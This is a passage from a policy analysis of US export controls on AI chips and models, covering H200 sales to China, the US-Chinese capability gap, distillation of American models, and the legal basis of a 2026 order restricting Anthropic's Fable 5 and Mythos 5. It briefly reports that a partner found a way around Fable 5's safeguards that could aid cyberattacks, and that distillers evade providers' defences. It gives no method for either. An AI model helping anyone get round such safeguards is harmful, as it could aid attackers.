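The H200 was a chance to test whether renewed sales would slow Huawei. After the United States began licensing H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026, one forecast put the H200's share of the computing power China would acquire that year at about 60%, and Huawei's at about 25%. McGuire had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

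Neither prediction came true. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November, about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

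Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them to China, according to Financial Express. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded the sale of most of the chips in storage. The 600,000 figure also comes from only two anonymous sources and may be too high.

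Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, including the rest of the server. Nvidia offered the chip to Chinese buyers for the equivalent of about 180,000 yuan. At that price, an H200 would cost less than Huawei's 950DT, and it has about twice the processing power. Few companies would choose the 950DT on those terms unless they worried about future supply or pressure from Beijing.

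In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach examined Chinese state media and commentary close to the government, and found warnings that imported chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers at a critical time and tie programmers more closely to Nvidia's CUDA software. Huang and David Sacks had presented dependence on American software as an advantage for the United States. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what the sales would do, which gave Beijing a reason to keep the chips out.

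The episode is stronger evidence against the policy of selling chips to China than against the theory behind it. The US government can permit a sale but can't make China accept it, and the Chinese government restricts the imports most likely to hurt Huawei. It reportedly wanted to approve imports of fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and wanted companies to use them for training and use Chinese chips for running models.

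Supporters of restriction also misjudged Beijing. McGuire saw its earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining ploy, and SemiAnalysis thought Beijing would relent once Huawei ran short of memory, but Beijing kept its limits during a severe shortage. Its refusal still supports the supporters' broader point that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington agrees to sell.

The episode can't show what would have happened without the 2022 controls. Beijing had let Nvidia dominate the market before they were imposed. Wang and Delach argue that the sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 made Chinese hesitation over the H200 reasonable, and they quote Chinese commentary warning that erratic American policy could interrupt supplies again. The restrictions may therefore have created distrust that later permission couldn't remove. Someone who believes this could think the original controls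 were a mistake and still expect little from lifting them now.

Nvidia also hasn't lost the whole Chinese market. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of its RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. If Beijing lets the cards in, they would be a better test than the H200 has been of whether American competition slows Huawei.

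### Running models and training them

Chinese chips now do a good deal of commercial work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for a response to begin, then received about 138 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. Requests were very long, averaging 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of that text.

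DeepSeek also published results for an unnamed competitor, which people in the industry take to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. The competitor produced 239 tokens a second for each user. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Ascend chip would earn 118 yuan an hour, 37% of the roughly 318 yuan each of the competitor's chips would earn. If the competitor was a B200, the Ascend did better than its processing power alone would suggest, because the Ascend 950DT has about 22% of a B200's processing power but half its memory speed. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek didn't publish what the chips or their electricity cost, so these figures don't show which is more profitable.

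Training a leading model is harder than running one. A company can serve each user with a fairly small group of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so slow connections or unreliable software can delay them all. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

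Other developers have managed smaller projects. Baidu trained a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights, adjusting it after its main training run. Huawei says its chips played some part in training DeepSeek's V4, but Quartz (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows how large a part.

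DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a campus in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would equal about 80,000 H100s on paper. The cluster should be large enough to show whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model, if DeepSeek uses it for training as well as for serving customers.

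## Whether less computing power leaves Chinese models behind

A shortage of chips serves American policy only if it leaves Chinese developers with worse models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Yet most estimates put the best Chinese models only four to nine months behind the best American ones.

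### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

DeepSeek's V3.2, one of the best Chinese models when it came out in December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.0 two weeks earlier. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 9.4-point gap is equivalent to about eight months. Comparing V3.2 with earlier American models gives a second estimate. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 and came out in April 2025, so V3.2 was at least seven and a half months behind.

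The two methods sometimes give different results. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI puts it at four. The top score rises in jumps, so a developer can be many points behind a model that is only a few months old. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for V3.2 is 141.0 to 147.2, a difference of about five months at the same rate.

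Other estimates also vary, from about four to eight months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

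The lag may have grown since then. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could reach nine months. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and the new ones put Chinese models slightly further behind than the old ones did.

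### What the indices miss

Developers can train a model, perhaps unintentionally, on questions like those in a published test. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). That figure comes from the Arena leaderboard, where people choose which of two answers they prefer. Two models can both please people with everyday answers even if one is much better at long or difficult tasks.

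The indices also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

### What the gap in chips predicts

Based on how model performance has improved with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. On this estimate, a policy that halved Chinese developers' computing power would put them only about three months further behind.

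The measured lag is about half what IFP's calculation predicts. Chinese developers must therefore make up for having fewer chips in other ways, or chips must matter less than IFP assumes.

### Getting more from fewer chips

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. For example, storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters, though using too few bits makes the model worse. American companies also work on efficiency, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes it as much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

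Matching an existing model takes less computing power each year, but researchers disagree about how much less. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the amount needed halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training of models with similar scores and gets a yearly factor of 16 or 60, depending on how it averages the results. The table shows how long a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait to match one of the leader's models.

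| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months |
| 20-fold, MIRI's forecast for the next year | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months |

The measured lag is closest to the lag implied by the fastest rate. But that rate probably includes some of the effect of distillation, because it comes from comparing models as their developers actually trained them.

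Efficiency helps a follower reach a level that the leader has already passed, but not necessarily catch up, because the leader can use the same techniques to go further. DeepSeek, for example, publishes many of its methods, so American companies can adopt them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured improvement in efficiency may come from better data, and from a few techniques that save more computing power in larger training runs. If so, developers with fewer chips benefit less from those techniques.

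Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that the practice tasks and specialised data that companies use to train models often become far cheaper within months. Followers can also read published research and skip ideas that the leader has tried and abandoned. Chinese companies have plenty of people who can use this knowledge. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin. However, many of them work in the United States.

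### Horinger and Colossus 2

A country with few chips could still train a leading model by putting enough of them in one place. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment, among other evidence, to estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In June 2025 it had the equivalent of 19,000.

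Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger would need about four months for a run that size, and Colossus 2 about nine days. Horinger could train a large model, but in the same four months Colossus 2 could train about fourteen, or train one and use the rest of the time for experiments. The comparison assumes that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's, but DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips gives reason to doubt that.

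Horinger is evidence against Jensen Huang's argument that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them because it has so much energy. Epoch AI's analysis, as reported by Xataka, found that chips are the bottleneck in China, not electricity. Nvidia's latest chips are also about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would have only about 40% of its computing power.

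Chinese companies also compete with one another for the chips China does have. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, this would make it hard to concentrate the chips in one project. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is right, one company can already gather enough chips for a large training run.

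### What distillation transfers

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has become more useful as American companies have spent more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most attempts at a hard problem may fail, and all of them use computing power. A company that trains its own model on the finished model's solution doesn't have to run the failed attempts.

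Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. That share rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. Distillation therefore lets Chinese developers copy the results of the part of American training that now uses the most computing power.

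A fairly small amount of data from one model can greatly improve another. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026.

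Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. The student model must already be capable, and it learns mainly the kinds of task that the developer gives the teacher model. Coding skill is especially easy to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but a customer can still see the code and most of the steps a model takes to write it, and can run the code to check that it works.

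### The accusations and China's answer

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory released in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They allegedly shared premium accounts among developers and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

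Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of the text a large model learns from in its first stage of training. But 800,000 post-training examples of 5,000 tokens each would total only 4 billion tokens, so the alleged amount could cover a good deal of post-training.

Part of the advisory doesn't fit the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three came out, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't appear until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it couldn't have used them for the original releases.

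American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official who knew about the talks. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

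The officials are right that distillation is common and not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and the agencies' complaint is largely about fake identities and broken contracts.

### How much distillation explains

The American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, testified to a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

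IFP's estimate falls between these positions. It calculates that Chinese models would otherwise trail by 13 months and that distillation cuts this lag by about 6.5 months. IFP equates that gain to two doublings of computing power, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. But the remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured lag, which leaves almost nothing for other factors to explain. If Chinese engineers are also unusually good at saving computing power, either distillation cuts the lag by less than 6.5 months or the chip shortage is more damaging than IFP assumes.

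American companies may soon provide better evidence by making distillation harder. Anthropic says early results suggest that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the defences last and IFP is right, the lag should grow towards 13 months as Chinese companies release new models. But BIS restricted rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which change caused any slowdown. Chinese developers are also looking for ways around the defences, and Anthropic expects them to find some.

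Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with the White House, but Zhang also told staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with rivals and would hardly let ByteDance overtake them, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

### Users, agents and experiments

Test scores measure what a model can do, not whether its developer has enough chips to run it for customers. Users complained that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was slow after its release in July 2025, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, Moonshot nearly ran out of servers after releasing Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscribers while it added servers, according to Creative Strategies'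 *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Turning customers away also leaves less money for the next model. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Agents, models that work on a task by themselves for hours, need even more computing power. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 chips to serve it. Each copy of the model can run many agents at once, but a company with a sixteenth of the chips can still run only about a sixteenth as many. This disadvantage will grow as companies give agents more of their coding and research.

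Reinforcement learning has the same requirement, because the model has to produce all the attempts it learns from. A company short of chips must therefore choose between serving customers, training its next model and testing new ideas. Qian notes that the shortage gives Chinese researchers less freedom to experiment and makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to hire people away from American ones.

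### What DeepSeek showed

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models that chip controls had failed. The company said training V3 cost $5.6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after R1 came out.

The $5.6 million is a plausible cost for the official training run, which is all it covers. In its technical report, DeepSeek counted about 2.8 million hours of use of Nvidia H800 chips, at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which means each chip averaged about a third of its peak speed, as is normal. The total leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. The American agencies call it misleading because it also leaves out the value of the data that DeepSeek allegedly took from American models.

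V3 did show that chips alone don't determine how good a model is. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 3 took about a hundred times as much computing power as training V3. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on Epoch AI's index, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5. At 14 points a year, the gap is only two months.

DeepSeek used the H800, an Nvidia chip it could buy legally until October 2023, so the 2025 releases did not show that Chinese companies could do without American chips. R1 did not show that DeepSeek could lead, either, because four months earlier OpenAI had released a preview of o1, which was also trained to reason at length before answering.

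DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, and said it planned to use more. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro suggests that DeepSeek had not caught up by April 2026.

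Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably the best Chinese model when it came out, but it is weak evidence that chips no longer matter. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken from American laboratories.

### What a lead of several months is worth

A lag of six to nine months delays Chinese access to a capability without preventing it. The usefulness of the delay depends on what the United States wants to do with the time.

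Cyber defence is probably the best use of a short lead. A model that finds flaws in software can help companies fix them before attackers have an equally capable model. According to CFR, American and British officials judged Kimi K3 to be about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, so defenders would have had about six months to make those fixes.

The military benefit is less certain. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes that developers give the Defense Department exclusive access to important new models before releasing them. But the department must test each model and build it into its systems. If that takes longer than the lead lasts, China may have a similar model before American forces can use the original.

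The lead matters for safety only if developers are willing to use the extra time for testing. David Sacks has argued that "every month counts", which suggests that no company should give up any of its lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, export controls won't produce the extra caution that some of their supporters hope for.

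If American companies slowed down, they might lose less of their lead than Sacks fears, because Chinese developers would have less American progress to copy, as in Gan's model. ChinaTalk argues that merely delaying the release of new models would have the same effect. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that what matters for this decision is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much Chinese progress is homegrown, which is the subject of the dispute over distillation.

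A lag of the same number of months could also matter more. If AI speeds up research and the top score rises by 28 points a year instead of 14, a six-month lag will be a gap of 14 points instead of 7.

### Why a lead doesn't stop release

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and the chip shortage gives them another reason to. As Mint explains, a company that can't serve all its users can let businesses with better access to Nvidia chips host the model. Mozilla counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers.

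Most people can't run the largest of these models on their own machines, but they can rent access from a host or use a smaller model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that open models also reduce the computing power manufacturers need to use AI, so China could gain an industrial advantage even if controls on training succeed.

A longer lag only delays the release of a given capability. If the lag stays between six and nine months and Chinese companies keep publishing their models, a model about as good as Claude Fable 5.2 will become available to download worldwide between May and August 2027.

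## Whether export law can hold back a finished model

Chip controls can delay a model but can't stop its release, so governments have also tried to control finished models. The United States wrote an export control on the weights of advanced models in January 2025 and never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models, and withdrew the order 18 days later. China proposed its own export controls on AI models that October.

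### Weights, outputs and access

Officials could try to control a model's weights, its outputs (the text and code it produces) or access to it over a network. Export law suits some of these better than others, because it was written for goods, software and documents that pass from one holder to another.

Export controls fit a model's weights best. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes weights as the actual item of technology. A licence requirement for weights would cover an American developer that wanted to give a copy to a cloud company in Brazil. It wouldn't affect ordinary customers of a hosted model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. But showing weights to many of the developer's foreign employees is a deemed export, so the requirement would apply to them too. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers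 needed to fix a dangerous model and make it harder for American companies to hire from abroad.

Export law can already cover a model's outputs. The EAR define technology by its content, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) do much the same for weapons. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the information. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong.

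According to Just Security, the developer of a hosted model is probably the exporter in such cases, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so a user who tricks the model could still put its developer in breach. Developers would find it very hard to comply, because the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about who and where they are, and an expert may need hours to classify a single piece of information.

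Access to a model fits export law worst. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model stays in the United States and only the use of its abilities crosses the border.

### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, also created a control category for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting later rounds of training, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and officials would have refused it by default for countries outside the rule's top tier of close allies. BIS thought no existing model met the test.

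The control exempted published weights, however large the model, and closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If any company had published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, every closed model below that level would have become exempt. Read literally, the exemption would have let a Chinese developer loosen an American rule by publishing a large enough model.

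Companies could also build closed models on published weights without a licence, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For a published model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would have been about 3 × 10²⁵. That is about 87 days of training on 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, so a company could have changed the model a good deal.

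Through a new foreign direct product rule, the rule also claimed authority over weights that developers abroad trained on chips or servers subject to the EAR. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to India, even if no American had worked on the model. A Chinese company that did the same would also have needed a licence, unless it published the weights.

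Developers never had to comply with any of this. BIS declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule and removed it in November 2026.

### Published software and free speech

The exemption for published weights follows an older one in the EAR, which exclude software and information that the public can get and pass on without restriction, partly because a government gains little by controlling what everybody already has. An open-weight model may not qualify if its licence forbids users to share the weights, and Mondaq notes that the exemption in the Diffusion Rule would have depended on a model's licence terms.

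The other reason is the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department, which then classed strong encryption as a weapon, told him he needed a licence to do so. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge held the next year that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The panel found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and court review.

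The Bernstein ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. That year the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts must also consider what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

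Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read a trillion numbers, so a court might treat weights as the working parts of a machine. Researchers do, however, share weights so that others can study and build on their work, much as Bernstein hoped to do with his code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

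BIS could narrow the exemption, since it is part of the agency's own regulations. It has done so before, by keeping some published encryption software under export control unless the software meets further conditions. But an order that stopped an American company from publishing its weights would raise the same question as Bernstein's case. An order about a hosted model would raise it much less directly, because the developer never meant to publish the model.

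### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, a few days later.

Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about the two models. The letter required a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within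 hours.

The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

BIS had often sent such letters, mainly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It adds that the government hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February.

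Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also said "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one hadn't gone through an interagency review. Skipping that review lets the government act within hours, which matters if a danger is urgent, but it also means no other department has to agree that the danger is real.

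Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The government withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported later in July that Mythos 5 was still available only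 to approved American institutions, though it no longer needed an export licence.

### The powers cited in the letter

The letter relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section supports the government's position by mentioning letters of this kind as one way to impose those controls. But it applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process. Kessler testified about the letter but not about the interagency process, so the testimony doesn't settle whether that process took place.

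The letter also cited section 744.22 of the EAR. This lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order that covered foreign nationals of every country. The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual grounds for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

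The government could reply that a narrower order wouldn't have worked. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada, or buy access through a reseller, as Chinese AI companies allegedly did to copy American models. This is a reasonable argument for covering anonymous customers in friendly countries, but a poor one for covering Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because the company knows who they are.

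BIS must also show that the EAR cover models. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a whole model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify one.

### Whether using a model releases it

Even if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were controlled technology, the government would have to show that letting someone use them was an export. The letter covered sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. A hosted model stays on its servers when someone uses it, so the argument is mostly about what counts as a release.

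BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. A release usually means handing over something like source code. Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it a stretch to treat this as a release. If it wasn't a release, the Commerce Department had no authority to stop foreign nationals inside the United States from using the models.

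The EAR's treatment of ordinary software also counts against the government. Under the EAR, deemed exports don't include object code, the compiled form of a program that machines can run but people can hardly follow. A company can therefore give a compiled program to a foreign engineer in California without a licence, even if it would need one to show that engineer the human-readable source code. The engineer then has a complete working copy, which is more than a Fable 5 user gets. The comparison is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export, but those users don't receive a copy of the model in any form.

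Cloud computing is probably the closest precedent. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated the use of software over a network as outside export controls if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. WilmerHale describes the November 2026 rule on rented chips as a significant exception to BIS's general advice on cloud computing. But that rule regulates chips in foreign data centres, so it doesn't help the government restrict a model whose weights have never left the United States.

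### The argument from distillation

The government would likely reply that giving users access to a model is equivalent to releasing it, because they can distill it. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export.

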